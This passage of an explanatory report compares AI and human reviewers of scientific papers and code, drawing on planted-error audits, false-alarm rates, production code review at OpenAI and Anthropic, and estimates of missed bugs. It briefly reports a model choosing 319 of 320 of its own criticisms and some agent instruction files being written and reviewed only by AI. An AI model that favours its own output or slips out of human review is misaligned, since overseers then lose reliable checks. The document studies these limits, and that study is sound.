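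In a separate experiment, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. All nine recommended accepting one rejected paper after reading its AI reviews, but most recommended rejecting it when they read the human reviews instead.

This comparison favours the human reviews, because the real area chair had read them before deciding. A model that reads them gets much of the information behind the decision that the researchers score it against. The higher figure for AI reviews therefore doesn't prove that they led to worse decisions, though a unanimous AI panel would have overruled the conference on about one submission in nine.

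### Why human judgement is an imperfect standard

A second human committee would also have disagreed with some of these decisions. In 2014 the conference NeurIPS had separate groups of reviewers assess the same papers. According to *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), a later analysis attributed half the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjectivity. If the other half reflects real quality, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate at only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with one reviewer's scores.

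Human reviewers also don't list every valid criticism. Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, had models write criticisms of papers submitted to the ICLR conference and compared them with the human reviews. For one paper, a model pointed out that the authors had extracted answers differently from reasoning models than from other models, which could distort the comparison. The human reviews contained no matching criticism. A point like this earns no credit in the main measure of missed weaknesses that Wei and colleagues used. If all eight models marked a paper down for a real flaw that the humans had overlooked, the analysis would even count their agreement as a shared error.

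The number of missed weaknesses also depends on who decides whether two comments make the same point. Parsa and Rezaei gave two models the same 45,568 pairs of AI and human criticisms, and GPT-5.6 Sol found 660 matches while DeepSeek V4 Flash found eight. Wei and colleagues checked their automated assessments against human annotations, which makes their figures more dependable.

Some reviews by people may contain text or ideas from a language model, which would make models and people look more alike than they are. In a survey after ICML 2026, 22.5% of the reviewers who had been forbidden to use a language model said they had used one (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). This is probably a smaller problem for Wei and colleagues, whose oldest reviews predate ChatGPT.

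Still, some differences between models and people look like faults in the models. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models drew more than half their criticisms from the appendix, the supplementary material at the end of a paper. Human reviewers give the main text more weight. If models from two companies both focus on the appendix, they may well overlook the same problems in the main argument.

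Studies comparing AI and human reviews have reached conflicting results. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that AI reviews beat unusually good expert reviews on every measure they could construct. They also describe two earlier comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

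Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects to King and Worthington's use of ChatGPT to compare human reviews with Claude's, because models tend to think alike. King and Worthington also used human judges, but these were former editors who had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. Li gives more weight to a survey of authors at the AAAI-26 conference, which added an AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. The authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but said the AI reviews' main faults were weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length.

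### Papers with planted errors

To find out what AI reviewers miss without relying on human reviews, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made one clean copy and three altered copies of each paper. Each altered copy usually contained four errors, one each in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general content. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a flipped sign on a minor term, to blatant, such as an abstract that contradicts the paper. All the preprints appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the original versions.

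The researchers tested twelve systems. Six consisted of a single model given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions. Claude Code, a coding agent, could also run programs and fetch papers. SKEPTHICAL, the researchers' own system, uses models from three companies. Some of its agents check calculations by running code or algebra software, others read the cited papers, and two models write separate general reports that a third model merges. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that the main systems found.

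| Reviewer | Astrophysics, all errors | Machine learning, all errors | Astrophysics, citations | Machine learning, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-sentence request** | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 63.9 | 22.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 43.9 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| **Detailed instructions** | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 81.1 | 18.2 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.3 | 72.2 | 20.9 | 57.8 |
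| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3 | 51.1 | 11.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 61.0 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 60.0 |
| **Team of agents** | | | | |
| SKEPTHICAL | 70.6 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 53.3 |

The choice of model and the instructions mattered more than the number of agents. With the same short request, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two small open models trained or built specially for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors.

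SKEPTHICAL found significantly more errors in astrophysics than GPT-5.5 did with detailed instructions, but not in machine learning. Its lead in astrophysics depends on the prompt. With a shorter version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 alone found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, within two points of SKEPTHICAL in both fields. SKEPTHICAL also made more model calls than GPT-5.5 alone, and Zubeldia and colleagues did not compare it with a single company's models at equal cost.

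The team's clearest advantage was in astrophysics citations, where its agents had to open the cited papers. Claude Code could have opened them too but never did. In machine learning, opening the papers made little difference, probably because the models already knew that literature better. This fits the theory that a check helps most when it provides information the model lacks.

#### False alarms and the human check

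Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms as the share of a system's criticisms of the clean copies that were clearly false. For SKEPTHICAL, this was 2.8% of 106 criticisms in astrophysics and 4.0% of 99 in machine learning. Most other systems stayed below 10%, but the three single models with detailed instructions ranged from 11.5% to 22.7% in machine learning. Criticisms of the mathematics were the least reliable. Among those made by the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

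These rates leave out criticisms that the judges found ambiguous, so authors might reject a larger share. SKEPTHICAL also had an advantage in mathematics, because the researchers used its own mathematics module to decide which criticisms were false. A mistake in that module could let a false alarm through both the original review and the researchers' check.

A panel of three models decided whether each review had found a planted error. One person made the same decisions for a single paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132. That is reassuring about the detection rates, but the person didn't check the false alarms. Models wrote the planted errors, which may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes researchers make.

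A second audit, *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), found similar variation among four models that reviewed 200 articles from 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. When each article contained one planted flaw in its methods or statistics, the models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. On the published versions, 75.6% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection, with rates for individual models from 17.5% to 100%. Published articles can have real faults, so not all of these recommendations were mistakes. But the models' standards differed so much that an author's result would depend heavily on which model the journal used.

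### Code review in regular use

Programmers usually submit a change for review before adding it to a shared program. At OpenAI, a model reviews every such change. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

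OpenAI deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The company wants a comment to appear only if its expected value is positive:

value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that the comment is right, S is the cost it saves if so, V is the cost of checking it and F is the extra cost of a false alarm. The value is positive when

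p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A warning about a bug that would waste an hour is worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 15 minutes, the chance has to be above 86%.

Instructions can make the reviewer report either everything it suspects or only serious bugs it is sure about. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole program and run code, it found more of the important problems and raised fewer false alarms. Special training reduced the false alarms further.

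Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that reviews nearly every code change at the company. Each agent looks for a different kind of problem, and a separate step checks the findings against what the code actually does. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the system. A person still has to approve every change. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the true error rate could be higher because a busy engineer may ignore a bad comment without marking it.

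Figures from different companies are hard to compare because the companies count different things. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns that applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault are separate outcomes. It also provides the table's figures for Google and the appliance maker Beko.

| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
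| OpenAI | AI comments that led to a code change | 52.7% |
| Beko | Automated comments that programmers marked as resolved | 73.8% |
| Google | All reviewers' comments that authors handled by applying a machine-suggested edit | 7.5% |
| Anthropic | AI findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |

#### What only real use can show

A laboratory test can show whether a reviewer finds known bugs, but not whether programmers will act on its comments. The test's raters may also misjudge those comments. In a talk about OpenAI's system, Trębacz said that even experienced engineers found it hard to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times, Trębacz had thought a comment on their own code was wrong and found only after an hour's investigation that the model was right. An outside rater with less time might have marked such a comment as a false alarm.

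*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports developers' complaints about AI reviewers in regular use. These include missed problems and comments that are wrong because the AI did not consider code or documents outside the change.

People may also become less careful when a model is checking the code. Trębacz said that some programmers had begun to treat the model's approval as a sign that code was safe. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. People may have been reading less carefully, but AI reviewers may also have made some human comments unnecessary, or the changes may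 have become longer.

### Review by the same model or a different one

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Programmers changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. The model can therefore find problems in its own code that programmers consider worth fixing.

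The lower rate for Codex's code could mean the reviewer overlooks some of the same problems as the writer. But Codex may also get different kinds of work, or programmers may be less willing to spend time on code they didn't write. Neither figure shows how many bugs the reviewer missed.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested how many known problems the reviewer could find with less computation. It found a substantial share even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, but its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code as computation decreased. An earlier version of the reviewer had flagged the known problems and people had confirmed them, so the test leaves out anything that both versions overlook. To find out what a different model would add, OpenAI would have to give another company's model the same changes and amount of computation.

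Parsa and Rezaei made part of that comparison for scientific papers. On 93 papers, 32 criticisms by GPT-5.6 Sol covered 38.7% of the problems that human reviewers had named, and 32 by DeepSeek V4 Flash covered 42.3%. Together they covered 53.5%, but some of the gain probably came from having twice as many criticisms.

Getting one model to repeat itself less can help as much as adding a second model. On ten papers, 512 criticisms from DeepSeek alone covered 44.9% of the problems that human reviewers had raised, while the same number from DeepSeek and a second model combined covered 76.4%. When the system rejected repeated points and told DeepSeek to find new ones, DeepSeek alone reached 78.7%. This took about five times as many tokens as DeepSeek's first attempt.

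Few authors would want to read 512 criticisms, and the models were poor at choosing the best ones. One list of 256 covered 79.3% of the human reviewers' points, with serious problems counting for more. A perfect choice of 32 would have kept that 79.3%, but the best model-based method kept only 44.2%. Choosing also brought back the problem of models favouring their own work. When Sol picked from mixed lists without knowing who had written each criticism, 319 of its 320 choices were its own.

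Some changes now go through without any human review. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 2,675 changes to the files that tell coding agents how to behave. AI both wrote and reviewed 417 of them (15.6%), and was the only reviewer of 148 (5.5%).

### Errors that nobody has counted

A company can count the comments its AI reviewer makes and the bugs users later report, but not the bugs nobody has found. OpenAI says fewer accepted changes now need a bug fix later, which is more useful evidence than the number of comments. But it gives no figure, and other improvements in the company's work could also have caused the drop.

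Comparing two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of the minimum number of bugs both missed. Suppose one finds 40 bugs and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's bugs, so if their errors are independent, it probably found about half of all the bugs. Since it found 30, the total would be about 60. Together the two found 50, so they missed about 10. If they tend to overlook the same bugs, as the models on the conference panel overlooked the same weaknesses, they probably missed more than that, but how many more can't be calculated from these counts.

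*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) makes the same argument about AI reviewers that select papers for human experts, and recommends that people also check a random sample of the papers the AI reviewers rejected. In its example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 submissions, and the experts accept 120 of them. The pattern of agreement among the AI reviewers suggests that they missed at least 150 other acceptable papers. To estimate the share of acceptable papers among the 800 rejected submissions to within five percentage points, experts would have to read 192 of them, almost as much work as reading the 200 selected papers.
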